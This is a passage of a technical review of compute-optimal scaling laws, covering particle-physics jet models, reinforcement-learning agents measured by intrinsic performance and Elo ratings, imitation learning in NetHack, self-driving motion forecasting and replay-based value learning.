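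All this tuning took about 5% of the project's 97,000 GPU-hours, whereas Porian and colleagues used more compute for their sweep of settings than for a single constant-rate scaling experiment. Using so little compute for tuning carries a risk, because the recipe relies on the pattern holding far beyond the tested range. The sweep over widths used 20 million jets in batches of 500, while the runs in the main experiment averaged more than a billion jets.

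The main experiment gave exponents near one half by every method:

| Method | Language, Hoffmann and colleagues | Jets |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 | 0.52 ± 0.01 |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 0.49 | 0.55 ± 0.02 |
| Surface fit | 0.46 (0.51 refitted) | 0.49 ± 0.03 |

The data exponents are one minus the size exponents, which gives 0.48, 0.45 and 0.51. The spread matters for extrapolation, because size exponents of 0.55 and 0.49 lead to model sizes that differ by a factor of 1.5 after a thousandfold increase in compute. These exponents are also for the sum of five losses, since the model classifies the jet and also predicts things like which particle tracks share an origin. A model that only classifies jets does best when it is smaller and trained on more jets for the same compute.

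*How to scale your HEP ML models* attributes the difference between its exponent and the 0.10 in *Carpe Datum* to its own tuned settings and larger datasets. Its finding about where the power law begins suggests how dataset size could matter. Below a few hundred million jets, model size and data hardly trade off, and the envelope is the training curve of one small model. The best size stays the same as the budget grows, so all the extra compute goes into data, and a fit to that region alone would give exponents near 0 for model size and 1 for data. A fit that mixes these runs with runs on more data would give a model-size exponent between 0 and one half, which is consistent with 0.10.

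The onset is clear in a version of the problem that takes less compute. The researchers trained a small network to compress each jet into 128 numbers, then trained simple classifiers on the compressed jets. A classifier with eight hidden units performed best at every dataset size up to about 100,000 jets, after which larger classifiers did better. This onset came thousands of times earlier than in the full problem, so a threshold found on one task can't be carried over to another. It has to be found for each task by checking that the best model changes as the budget grows.

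Onset cannot be the whole explanation, because the ATLAS study had 7.7 billion jets, well past the threshold. Untuned settings could also have made its large runs look worse than they should, and it reached its highest budgets partly by repeating jets in oversized networks. The newer study changed several of these things at once, without the one-change-at-a-time comparison that Porian and colleagues made for language, so how much each one contributed is unknown. I would guess that tuning matters a good deal, given how much it mattered for text.

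### A test with a known answer

The true irreducible loss is unknown for real data, so a fitted value can't be checked against it. The jet researchers therefore built a problem where they knew it. They added random noise to the outputs of a "teacher" network with random, fixed parameters, then trained "student" networks of increasing width to imitate the noisy outputs, using new examples at every step. No student can predict the noise, so the lowest possible loss equals the noise variance, which they set to 0.010.

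All three methods agreed that model size and data should each grow roughly as the square root of compute, but they differed on the loss. The envelope first fell steeply, then followed a clean power law, and flattened only close to the loss floor. A curve fitted directly to that last stretch put the floor at 0.0101, while the surface fit put it at 0.011, about 10% too high. One set of constants could not match all three stretches, so the surface fit predicted losses that were too low along the power-law stretch and then levelled off too soon. For this reason the researchers recommend the envelope and isoFLOP methods.

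Czech and colleagues recommend the surface fit. This advice conflicts less than it seems to with the other advice, because they generated their simulated losses from the Chinchilla formula, so the formula was certain to have the right shape. In that case the surface fit recovers the constants almost perfectly, and the parabola is the weaker approximation. The student networks were actually trained, and their steep early descent does not follow the formula. A surface fit is therefore a reasonable choice when all the runs lie in the power-law range, but a poor one when the grid also includes the onset or the approach to the floor. Once the training runs exist, it takes little extra work to apply all three methods and compare the answers, as the jet study did.

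No method can estimate the loss floor from the power-law stretch alone, because a pure power law fitted the envelope there with no visible bend. The measured jet results lie on this stretch, and the researchers say they cannot estimate the floor reliably. CERN reports no sign of saturation in the ATLAS data and expects that, if the scaling laws continue to hold, performance would still be improving at 100 billion or even a trillion jets. That may be right, but the curve for the student networks looked equally straight until shortly before it flattened, so the absence of saturation so far is weak evidence that improvement would continue that far.

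## Measuring performance where no test loss exists

The methods above all rely on a test loss, but an agent that learns a game from rewards has none, because nobody has supplied the right move for each situation. Researchers usually judge such an agent by its average score over many plays, which can stall and jump even while the agent learns steadily.

In StarPilot, the agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of ten for reaching the end of the level, and the game ends early if an enemy destroys the agent. The bonus helps to explain why going from 10 points to 20 takes little extra skill. If the designers had set the bonus at 50, the same agents would have produced a differently shaped learning curve. A power law fitted to these scores would reflect the scoring rules as much as the learning.

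### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute that any model in its family needs to match its average score, where the models in a family differ only in size and length of training. Suppose the models in a family need at least $10^{14}$ FLOPs to average 10 in StarPilot. Every agent in that family that averages 10 then has an intrinsic performance of $10^{14}$ FLOPs, including one that used $10^{15}$ FLOPs because its network was too large.

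Intrinsic performance depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or making the bonus larger for agents that already collect it, leaves it unchanged as long as better agents still score higher. Without the unevenness of the scoring, the learning curves followed the law given earlier, which has one term for model size and one for the number of steps the agent takes in its environment. Intrinsic performance grows as a power of model size if the agent can take unlimited steps, and as a power of the number of steps if the model can be as large as necessary.

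The evidence for the law comes from the parts of each learning curve where the model is too large or too small for the compute it has used so far. A good fit along the compute-optimal frontier is not evidence, because intrinsic performance equals compute there by definition. Away from the frontier, the law fitted closely in every environment, though only after Hilton and colleagues left out the start of training.

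Measuring intrinsic performance directly would require training many model sizes several times each, since two runs of the same agent can differ widely. Hilton and colleagues instead estimated the constants of the law and the conversion from score to intrinsic performance together. A search program tries different values for the constants. For each set of values, a second routine finds the increasing function from score to intrinsic performance that best fits the law, and the search keeps the values with the smallest error. This method uses every point on every learning curve, whereas the envelope method uses only the best ones.

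Under this definition, intrinsic performance cannot predict the score that a larger budget will reach. A tenfold larger budget, well divided between model size and training time, gives ten times the intrinsic performance by definition. Converting that into a score requires the conversion curve, which stops at the best score reached in the experiment. The law can still extrapolate to untried model sizes within the range of known scores. For the hard version of StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues estimated that an infinitely wide network would match the final score of their largest model in about half as many steps.

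### The exponents and how far to trust them

Hilton and colleagues applied this analysis to three games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. They also studied a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and the toy task in which an agent names handwritten digits. When they varied the width of the networks, they found these allocation exponents for model size:

| Environment | Allocation exponent |
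|---|---|
| FruitBot (Procgen), easy and hard | 0.40 and 0.42 |
| CoinRun (Procgen), easy and hard | 0.46 and 0.43 |
| StarPilot (Procgen), easy and hard | 0.65 and 0.54 |
| Naming digits, ten horizon lengths | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 0.76 |

They caution against conclusions that depend on the precise values. They cite the shared learning-rate schedule, noisy learning curves, and networks whose proportions they had not optimised. In the digit task with long horizons, the largest networks never reached the frontier in the available training time, so those exponents are probably too low. The Dota 2 result comes from a single run of each network. Their method also resembles the one that gave Kaplan and colleagues 0.73 for text, and they leave open whether careful measurement would give 0.5 everywhere.

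Making the networks deeper instead of wider lowered the exponent for easy StarPilot from 0.65 to 0.51. Because a change in architecture alone can shift the exponent this much, the range from 0.40 to 0.80 across games is weak evidence that games really differ in how the best model size grows.

Two of the environments had a smooth performance measure that does not have to be defined in terms of compute. In CoinRun, an agent scores 10 if it collects the coin at the end of the level and 0 otherwise. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with exponents of 0.40 on the easy version and 0.48 on the hard one, so a tenfold increase in intrinsic performance cuts the ratio by a factor of about 2.5 or 3. Using this ratio instead of intrinsic performance moved the allocation exponents to 0.53 and 0.48.

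For Dota 2, the smooth measure was TrueSkill, a rating that players earn by competing with one another. It tracked intrinsic performance well except among the strongest agents, where progress seemed to approach a ceiling. Two plausible formulas put that ceiling at 35 and 54 TrueSkill points, so the data were not enough to determine its value.

### Ratings for two-player games

In a contest between two players, the chance of winning depends on both of them, so an agent has no score of its own. The Elo system, which chess tournaments use, gives each player i a rating $r_i$ so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

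$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. Adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction, so a rating has no meaning outside its group of players. The system also assumes that strength is transitive, so ratings can't predict the winner in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one rival and loses to the other.

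If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, playing strength follows a power law in compute. A player with Elo rating $r$ has strength $\gamma = 10^{r/400}$, and player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. If the rating rises by $s$ points for every tenfold increase in compute $C$, strength grows as $C^{s/400}$.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured such a line for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a board game by playing against itself and searching ahead through possible moves. Jones then rated 2,800 snapshots from these runs by playing about 700 million matches between them.

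The program MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9. Jones set its rating to zero, so an agent's rating measures how far it is from perfect play, and an agent at −50 is almost perfect. On each board, the best rating stayed level at first, then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Each doubling of compute during the rise added about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three.

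Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Since the curves had the same shape on every board, a fit to the small boards predicted the frontiers on larger ones, and the error shrank as Jones added more small boards. Intrinsic performance cannot be used to make this kind of forecast, although Jones's method works only up to perfect play.

Neumann and Gros (2022) used ratings to find the best network size in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of lining up five tokens on a board whose quarters rotate. After long training, strength grew with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{0.88}$ in Connect Four and $N^{0.87}$ in Pentago. For agents of the best size at each compute budget $C$, strength grew as $C^{0.55}$ in both games.

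The allocation exponent follows from these two results. If an agent of size N has strength proportional to $N^{0.88}$, and the best agent at budget C has strength proportional to $C^{0.55}$, then its size must grow as

$$N^* \propto C^{0.55/0.88} \approx C^{0.62}$$

Applying the same division to the loss formula gives the allocation exponent derived earlier, $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Neumann and Gros compared the predicted slope with the sizes of the agents that performed best at each budget, and it matched well in both games.

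They deliberately kept most hyperparameters at a published example's defaults, and they warn that tuning could change the exponents, as it did for language. They also found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess systems, lie far below their curve. If the curve held for those games, networks up to 100 times larger would have reached higher ratings for the same training compute. It is far from certain that it does, because DeepMind's systems used a different type of network on much harder games.

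Board games also offer an unusual chance to compare playing strength with a true test loss. The right answers can come from a solver, a program that works out the result of perfect play from a given position. Neumann and Gros measured their networks' loss against a solver's answers and found that this loss poorly predicted how playing strength scaled.

Their later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), suggests one reason why a lower loss may not mean stronger play. In Checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing game, agents' ratings rose with network size and then abruptly began to fall. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions are among the most common in the training data. The larger networks predicted these positions better but became worse at early positions, which matter more for winning. Agents with other hyperparameters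 reached higher ratings in Oware, so the ratings had not peaked at the limit of perfect play. A smooth rating law in Connect Four therefore does not guarantee one in another board game.

### Contests between agents that play alone

Most games that agents learn by trial and reward have only one player, so *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, published in October 2026 by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, simulates contests between agents to give them Elo ratings. The researchers compared the final agent from every training run and one agent that moves at random. Every agent played the same 1,024 instances of each game, which the researchers had set aside for testing. For each pair of agents, each instance counts as one match, which the agent with the higher score wins, and a tie gives each agent half a win. A standard fit converts the win rates into ratings,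 with the random agent's rating set to zero.

The study used StarPilot and Craftax, a game in which the agent fights enemies and descends through a dungeon. All the agents learned with A2C, which trains one network output to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. The study has two stages so that poor hyperparameters do not distort the comparison of model sizes.

In the first stage, Zheng and colleagues tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four network sizes at each of several small budgets. Scores vary so much between runs that the best setting in one experiment may be best only by luck, so they repeatedly resampled the runs, recorded the best setting each time, and fitted power laws to all the recorded settings. The best batch size grew as $C^{0.39}$ in StarPilot and $C^{0.26}$ in Craftax, while the best learning rate changed little. They then used laws fitted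 to budgets of up to $10^{16}$ FLOPs to predict the best settings at $10^{17}$. The predicted settings averaged 32.0 in StarPilot, against 32.3 for the best settings in the grid, and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax.

In the second stage, they used these laws to set up isoFLOP profiles at six budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOPs, with ten runs of each network. They measured model size in FLOPs per frame, the compute the agent spends on each observation in training, so the total budget is model size times the number of frames. The best model size grew as $C^{0.44}$ in StarPilot and $C^{0.43}$ in Craftax, so the number of frames grew slightly faster, as $C^{0.56}$ and $C^{0.57}$.

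These exponents should be close to those for parameter count, because widening these networks raises parameters and FLOPs per frame at nearly the same rate. They are lower than the 0.54 and 0.65 that Hilton and colleagues found for StarPilot. The newer study tuned its settings and used separate runs for each budget, which removes two of the known sources of error. It also used a different learning algorithm, so the gap can't be attributed to tuning alone.

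Zheng and colleagues fitted their laws on budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOPs and then tested them on larger ones. At $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the predicted size was 31% above the measured best in StarPilot and 3% above it in Craftax. The 31% error made little difference, since a network of the predicted size rated only eight points below the best one. Near the best size, ratings change little with model size, as loss does for language models.

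The rating itself followed a straight line against the logarithm of compute, rising by 241 points for every tenfold increase in StarPilot and by 224 in Craftax. An agent with ten times the compute should thus beat its predecessor in about 80% and 78% of the simulated matches. The predictions compare with the results as follows:

| Budget | Rating | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ FLOPs | Predicted | 1,152 | 2,043 |
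| $10^{18}$ FLOPs | Best measured | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| $10^{19}$ FLOPs | Predicted | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| $10^{19}$ FLOPs | Achieved | 1,312 | 2,186 |

At $10^{18}$, one prediction is about 40 points too high and the other about 40 points too low. An agent with a 40-point lead wins about 56% of its matches. At $10^{19}$, 100 times the largest fitted budget, both predictions are about 80 points too high, and a lead of that size corresponds to winning 61% of matches. Zheng and colleagues consider this accurate, and I agree that it is for an extrapolation of that length.

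However, progress may have slowed over the last step, from $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. Networks of the predicted size gained 210 points in StarPilot, compared with the 241 implied by the law, and 123 in Craftax, compared with 224. Zheng and colleagues trained just one network size at the largest budget, so the shortfall could come from a flattening curve, a poorly chosen size or hyperparameters that no longer suited the run.

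The same kind of line did much worse when fitted to the average score. In StarPilot it matched the budgets used for fitting well but missed the larger ones by more than the Elo line did. In Craftax it did not match even the data used for fitting, and its error at $10^{18}$ was very large. Both lines describe the same agents, which supports the idea that the problem lies in the scoring.

The largest Craftax agent reached 54.0% on the benchmark after training on 135 billion frames. The best published result had been 20.6%, from an agent trained on 4 billion frames. The result shows that a simple algorithm can keep improving with far more compute, but not how much of the gain came from choosing the right network size. Measuring that would require training a badly sized network with the same $10^{19}$ FLOPs.

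The Elo law did not predict the 54.0% either, only a rating of 2,267 within a closed league of agents. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such a rating has no direct meaning in terms of the game. A one-point win counts as much as a fifty-point win. To turn a predicted rating into a predicted score, a researcher needs to know how the two are related at levels no agent has yet reached, and the same missing knowledge limits intrinsic performance.

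Ratings still have an advantage over intrinsic performance because researchers measure them from results rather than compute. A prediction about a rating can therefore fail, so testing it at a larger budget is informative. A relative rating is enough for deciding how to divide a budget, since the aim is only to find the agent that beats the others. It is much less useful for predicting whether a robot will drop fewer than one cup in a thousand. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every environment has a scaling law, partly because a smaller network overtook a larger one in Craftax for a while as the budget grew.

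### Learning from recordings of an expert

An agent can also learn by behavioural cloning, in which it trains on recordings of an expert's play to predict the expert's next action, just as a language model predicts the next token. This gives a test loss, which is the agent's error in predicting actions in recordings it has not seen. But the loss measures how closely the agent imitates the expert and doesn't directly measure how well it plays. A single wrong move can lead to situations the expert never faced, where the agent has nothing to copy.

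Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, tested whether lower imitation loss leads to higher game scores. They studied eight Atari games and, in most detail, NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that generates a new dungeon for each game. Their NetHack agents learned to imitate AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules. The researchers extended a public dataset of recordings of its play from about 3 billion steps to 55 billion and trained transformers of 200,000 to 200 million parameters on it. They plotted isoFLOP profiles for both the loss and the average score each agent achieved when playing.

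In all the games, the average score rose smoothly as the lowest loss at each budget fell. In NetHack, the model size that gave the lowest loss grew as $C^{0.61}$ and the amount of data as $C^{0.39}$. For the highest score, the exponents were 0.51 and 0.49.

For 40 billion steps of recordings, the loss law recommended a model of 138 million parameters, while the score law recommended one of 32 million. A laboratory that followed the loss law would therefore build a model about four times larger, at about four times the cost. The evidence that the exponents truly differ is weak, though. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.52 to 0.71 for loss and from 0.43 to 0.59 for score, and when Tuyls and colleagues fitted a formula to all the runs, both exponents came out near 0.6.

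They tested the laws by training models of the recommended sizes. The 138-million-parameter model reached almost exactly the predicted loss. The models chosen by score did slightly better than predicted, perhaps because they used a decaying learning rate while the earlier runs kept it constant. The best of them averaged 7,784 points with a standard starting character, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recordings.

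AutoAscend's recordings average about 17,300 points with the same character, and the fitted curve levels off well short of that. In the Atari games, the agents reached the expert's score in every game but one, where the researchers did not use a large enough budget. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that the NetHack agents lacked information that AutoAscend used. AutoAscend keeps track of the whole game so far, and the loss kept improving as the researchers let the model see more past steps, up to about 4,000. It also improved when they showed the model the character's inventory, which earlier studies had left out. If missing information sets the limit, extra compute cannot remove it, and even a perfect copy would play no better than the expert.

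Tuyls and colleagues also trained NetHack agents from scratch with reinforcement learning. The isoFLOP method gave an exponent of 0.43 for model size, the same as in Craftax, while fitting a formula to the runs gave 0.60. They then used each fit to predict what an agent would need to reach the average human score of about 127,000. The isoFLOP laws predicted 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion steps, and the fitted formula predicted 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion steps. Both agents would use about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, roughly five million times the largest budget in the experiment. Extrapolating that far turns a modest difference in the exponent into a fifteenfold difference in model size.

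### From predicting traffic to driving

Self-driving software can learn from recordings to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move. Researchers can then score its predictions against what really happened, which they call an open-loop test because the predictions never affect the traffic. In a closed-loop test, the software drives in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next.

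Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, studied both tasks at the self-driving company Waymo. Their transformers receive five seconds of a traffic scene's history and predict the next eleven seconds of movement for eight road users, in steps that serve as tokens. The data cover about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models of 0.9 to 118 million parameters at seven compute budgets and used isoFLOP profiles to find the best size for each budget.

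The best model size grew as $C^{0.63 \pm 0.08}$ and the number of examples as $C^{0.44 \pm 0.06}$. A tenfold larger compute budget should therefore go into a model 4.3 times as large, trained on 2.8 times as many examples. The two exponents add up to slightly more than one because they were fitted separately, and the excess is within the error.

Every run used the same batch size and peak learning rate. Using one learning rate for all sizes raised Pearce and Song's exponent for text, so the driving exponent could be too high for the same reason. Given the uncertainty, a true value near one half would not be surprising.

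The coefficient differs much more clearly from that of language models. At the same budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and so trained on far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this may be because most driving is uneventful, so a model must see a great deal of it to learn the rare situations, and because driving may require less stored knowledge than language. Small models suit cars, which must run the software on board and react quickly.

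To test driving itself, the researchers gave each model a short extra round of training in planning a path for the car along a given route. This took at most a thousandth of the original compute, so differences between the models came almost entirely from the main training. Each model then drove 30-second scenarios in a simulator where some of the other road users could react to it. Every tenth of a second, the model sampled 128 possible paths, a fixed rule picked one, and the car followed it until the next sample.

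A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as training compute grew, following a curve of the same form as the loss curve. The researchers adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, so that a model could not look safer just by driving timidly.

This is encouraging, but two of the three kinds of failure are departures from what the human driver did, so the closed-loop measure still partly measures imitation. A separate count of collisions would be more informative. The budgets also span little more than two orders of magnitude, which the researchers say is too short a range to establish a power law for the driving measures. For one open-loop measure, a parabola fitted better.

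Earlier studies had found that models with better open-loop results often drove no better in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models with different designs and training objectives, while theirs changed only the scale of one design. Imitation loss may thus be useful for choosing a model's size within one family but a poor way to judge which family drives best. Even within their family, the models that predicted paths most accurately at small budgets tended to be smaller than those with the lowest loss. Similarly, the best-scoring NetHack agents were smaller than the best imitators.

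## Training time when the agent generates its own data

A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data by acting, so the data change as it improves, whereas a language model's training text does not depend on what the model predicts. In StarPilot, enemies soon destroy an unskilled agent, so it sees little beyond the opening of each level, and only a better agent collects examples from the end. Zheng and colleagues give the data's dependence on the agent as one reason why reinforcement learning might follow different scaling laws from language modelling.

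Generating the data also takes computation. The agent runs its network once on each step to choose an action, and again when it learns from the result. For Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues counted two forward passes and one backward pass per step, which makes 8 FLOPs per parameter, compared with 6 for a language model. Their Procgen agents trained on recent steps several times, which took nine forward and seven backward passes per step. Running the game takes further computation, and the amount does not depend on the network.

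The number of training steps needed also varies by task, with a 2,000-fold gap between Dota 2 and the digit task. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from the horizon, which is how far ahead an agent must learn to link its actions to the rewards they affect.

### Why a longer horizon needs more data

In a game with a long horizon, a reward may depend on an action the agent took hundreds of steps earlier. The learning algorithm cannot determine which action led to the reward, so it spreads credit over many actions, most of which had no effect on it. The misplaced credit adds noise, so the agent needs more examples to average it out.

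Hilton and colleagues used the digit task to measure this effect because they could change the horizon without changing anything else. At each step the agent sees a random digit, names it, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its answer has no influence on the next digit, so the true horizon is a single step. The algorithm, however, also credits each answer with later rewards, after multiplying a reward that comes k steps later by $\gamma^k$. The number γ is the discount rate. The researchers set it to

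$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}$$

and varied h, the horizon length, from 1 to 256. With h at 1, γ is zero and the agent gets credit only for the answer it has just given. With h at 256, γ is about 0.992, and the credit for naming a 7 also depends on how well the agent does on the next few hundred digits.

Since the digits are independent, the variances of the later rewards simply add up. If a single reward has variance Var(r), the variance of the noise is

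$$(\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots)\,\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

This noise passes into the gradient that trains the network. The variance of the gradient therefore has one part that is inherent in the task and another that grows almost in proportion to h. A batch c times larger cancels a c-fold increase in variance exactly, at the price of c times as many steps. The number of steps needed to reach a given skill should then be a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon:

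$$E(h) \approx E_0 + E_1 h$$

To check this, Hilton and colleagues counted the steps that networks of each size took to reach a 1% error rate. Plotted against the horizon, the counts closely fitted straight lines, though less well for short horizons and larger networks. At the shortest horizons, the number of steps fell as the horizon grew, which the researchers attributed to poorly chosen settings, such as the learning-rate schedule.

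Once the horizon h is large enough for the constant to be negligible, doubling h doubles the number of steps that every network needs. The network size that was best at one budget is then best at twice that budget, so the optimum becomes $N^* \propto (C/h)^a$. The allocation exponent stays the same and the coefficient falls. The fitted laws did move this way, but their exponents also drifted down as the horizon grew, probably partly because the largest long-horizon networks were trained only briefly.

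Under the fitted laws, a network of 500,000 parameters is the best size for a budget of about $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ petaflop-days at a horizon of 1, and for about four times that budget at a horizon of 256. A 256-fold longer horizon raised the compute only fourfold, so the constant still mattered in most of the experiment. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether any realistic task has a negligible constant.

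The digit task therefore supplies a mechanism for the 2,000-fold gap with Dota 2 but does not come close to reproducing it. To cover real games, Hilton and colleagues speculatively propose a looser notion of horizon, defined as how long rewards lag behind the actions the agent is currently learning. This lag could grow during training as the agent moves from skills with quick feedback to skills with slow feedback, and γ would only set an upper limit on it. The digit task also leaves out exploration, since any single correct answer earns a reward, whereas in many games an agent must stumble on a rare success before it can learn from it.

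### Paying for the simulator

Up to this point, the budget has covered only the network. To include the game, Hilton and colleagues express the cost of simulating one step as $N_e$, the number of parameters in a network that would cost the same to run. In units where one parameter costs one unit per step, the total budget is

$$C = (N + N_e)\,E$$

The derivation of the best size goes through as before. Substituting $E = C/(N+N_e)$ into the reinforcement-learning law, $1/I^\beta = A/N^{\alpha_N} + B/E^{\alpha_E}$, and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

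$$\left(1 + \frac{N_e}{N}\right)\frac{\alpha_N A}{N^{\alpha_N}} = \frac{\alpha_E B}{E^{\alpha_E}}$$

The factor in brackets is the only change from the condition without a simulator. It is there because making the network 1% larger now increases the compute per step by less than 1%. If the network accounts for half the compute in a step, the increase is only 0.5%, so the agent gives up less data for the extra parameters.

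Let $N_0^*$ be the best size at the same total budget if the simulator were free. Rearranging the condition gives

$$N^* = N_0^*\left(1 + \frac{N_e}{N^*}\right)^{\frac{1-\alpha_E}{\alpha_N+\alpha_E}}$$

With the constants for the hard version of StarPilot ($\alpha_N = 0.453$ and $\alpha_E = 0.533$), the power is about 0.47. Compared with its size if the simulator used no compute, the best network is about 1.4 times as large when the simulator uses as much compute as the network, and about three times as large when the simulator uses ten times as much.

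A network that uses much less compute than its simulator is usually inefficient. Suppose the network uses a tenth as much compute per step. Doubling its size raises the total compute per step by 9%, from 1.1 to 1.2 times $N_e$, so the same compute budget allows 8% fewer steps. With the StarPilot constants, the size term in the law falls by 27% and the data term rises by less than 5%. The larger network is then worse only if the data term is already nearly six times the size term, which happens only when the agent has had very little training. Hilton and colleagues conclude that a network that uses far less compute than its environment is efficient only at very small budgets, at least for agents that train from scratch. When the network uses much more compute than the simulator, the bracket is close to 1 and the law reduces to the old power law.

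According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, robot simulation is requiring more computation as researchers take on tasks such as handling objects with a many-jointed hand, because the simulator has to work out complicated contacts between surfaces. When each step takes more computation, researchers can respond by using a larger network or by learning more from each step.

### Learning from stored steps

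The agents in the StarPilot, Craftax and Dota 2 experiments learn from a step soon after taking it and then discard it, because it reflects an earlier version of their behaviour. This is wasteful when steps are hard to collect. Hilton and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely wide network would need about 18 million steps to average 20 points in StarPilot, about 10,000 times as many as a person needs, although a person already knows how to recognise objects on a screen.

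Value-based methods store old steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Their central network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given situation. Old steps remain useful for training the critic because they record what an action led to, regardless of how the action was chosen. The update-to-data ratio, σ, is the number of training updates for each new environment step. With σ at 4, the agent updates its networks four times on batches from the buffer after each step.

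Training time now has two parts, the number of new steps E and the number of updates on each. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, estimate the compute as

$$C \approx 10\,N\,b\,\sigma\,E$$

where b is the batch size. The multiplier is 10 because calculating the critic's error takes more forward passes than calculating a language model's loss.

Rybkin and colleagues kept the size of each network fixed and varied σ, the batch size and the learning rate. They used three algorithms on 12 simulated control tasks. The number of new steps that an agent needed to reach a given score followed

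$$E(\sigma) \approx E_{\min} + \left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $E_{\min}$, s and α are fitted constants. More updates per step reduced the need for new steps, down to a minimum that no amount of replay could remove. Compute generally went up at the same time, so an experimenter can buy data with compute or save compute by collecting more data.

The best trade-off between compute and new steps depends on how many FLOPs each step is counted as. If that number is δ, the total budget is $C + \delta E$, where δ has the same role as $N_e$ above. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best σ followed a power law in this total. A law fitted to smaller budgets also predicted good values of σ for two larger, held-out budgets.

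The best batch size and learning rate both fell as σ rose. According to the researchers, when σ is high and batches are large, the critic sees the same steps so often that it overfits to them and does worse on the situations the agent meets next. Frequent updates also make the critic gradually lose its ability to fit new targets (plasticity loss), and a lower learning rate counteracts this. An experiment that raised σ without adjusting the batch size and learning rate would therefore make replay look less useful than it is.

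### Dividing compute between network size and replay

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) added network size to this analysis. On four simulated humanoid robot tasks, they trained critics of different widths with σ from 1 to 8 and many batch sizes, then tested wider networks and higher values of σ. They also refitted earlier results from 13 other tasks.

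Fu and colleagues' main finding is that larger batches can make small critic networks overfit, an effect they call TD-overfitting. A critic learns to predict the reward just received plus its own estimate of future reward, and the gap between its prediction and this target is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Larger batches reduced the TD error on the training steps for networks of every size. On held-out steps, however, they left the error of narrow networks (256 or 512 units wide) about the same or made it worse, while wide networks kept improving until the batches became extremely large.

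Here the large networks did better on both the training steps and the held-out ones, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where large models memorise their training data. Fu and colleagues attribute the effect to the targets. A small critic has to use the same features for many situations, so correcting its estimate for one disturbs its estimates for others, which feed into its next targets. Large batches fit these bad targets more closely than small batches, whose updates are noisier.

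They tested this by training a second, "passive" critic to match the main critic's targets without helping to produce them. When the main critic was narrow, the passive critic had a high error on held-out steps, even if the passive critic was wide. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets quite well. This is good evidence that the problem comes more from the targets a small network produces than from its capacity to fit them. However, the TD error measures how closely a critic matches moving targets, and a critic can match its targets without predicting future reward accurately.

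Batch size should therefore rise with network size and fall with σ. At σ = 8, the best batch sizes for the smallest and largest networks differed by a factor of about 40. The exact batch size matters less. Batches 2 to 4 times too large needed about 18% more data, and batches 8 to 16 times too small needed about 52% more.

With batch sizes chosen this way, the number of new steps needed for a given score followed a law with one term for replay and one for network size:

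$$E(\sigma,N) \approx E_{\min} + \left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{m}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here m and β are further constants from the fit. Fu and colleagues take compute to be proportional to σNE. For a fixed number of new steps, the cheapest combination satisfies

$$\alpha\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} = \beta\left(\frac{m}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

This is the language-model condition with updates per step in place of training tokens, and it makes the best network size grow as $\sigma^{\alpha/\beta}$. If each simulated step takes more compute, more replay and a larger network are justified, but the balance between them doesn't change because the condition doesn't depend on the compute per simulated step.

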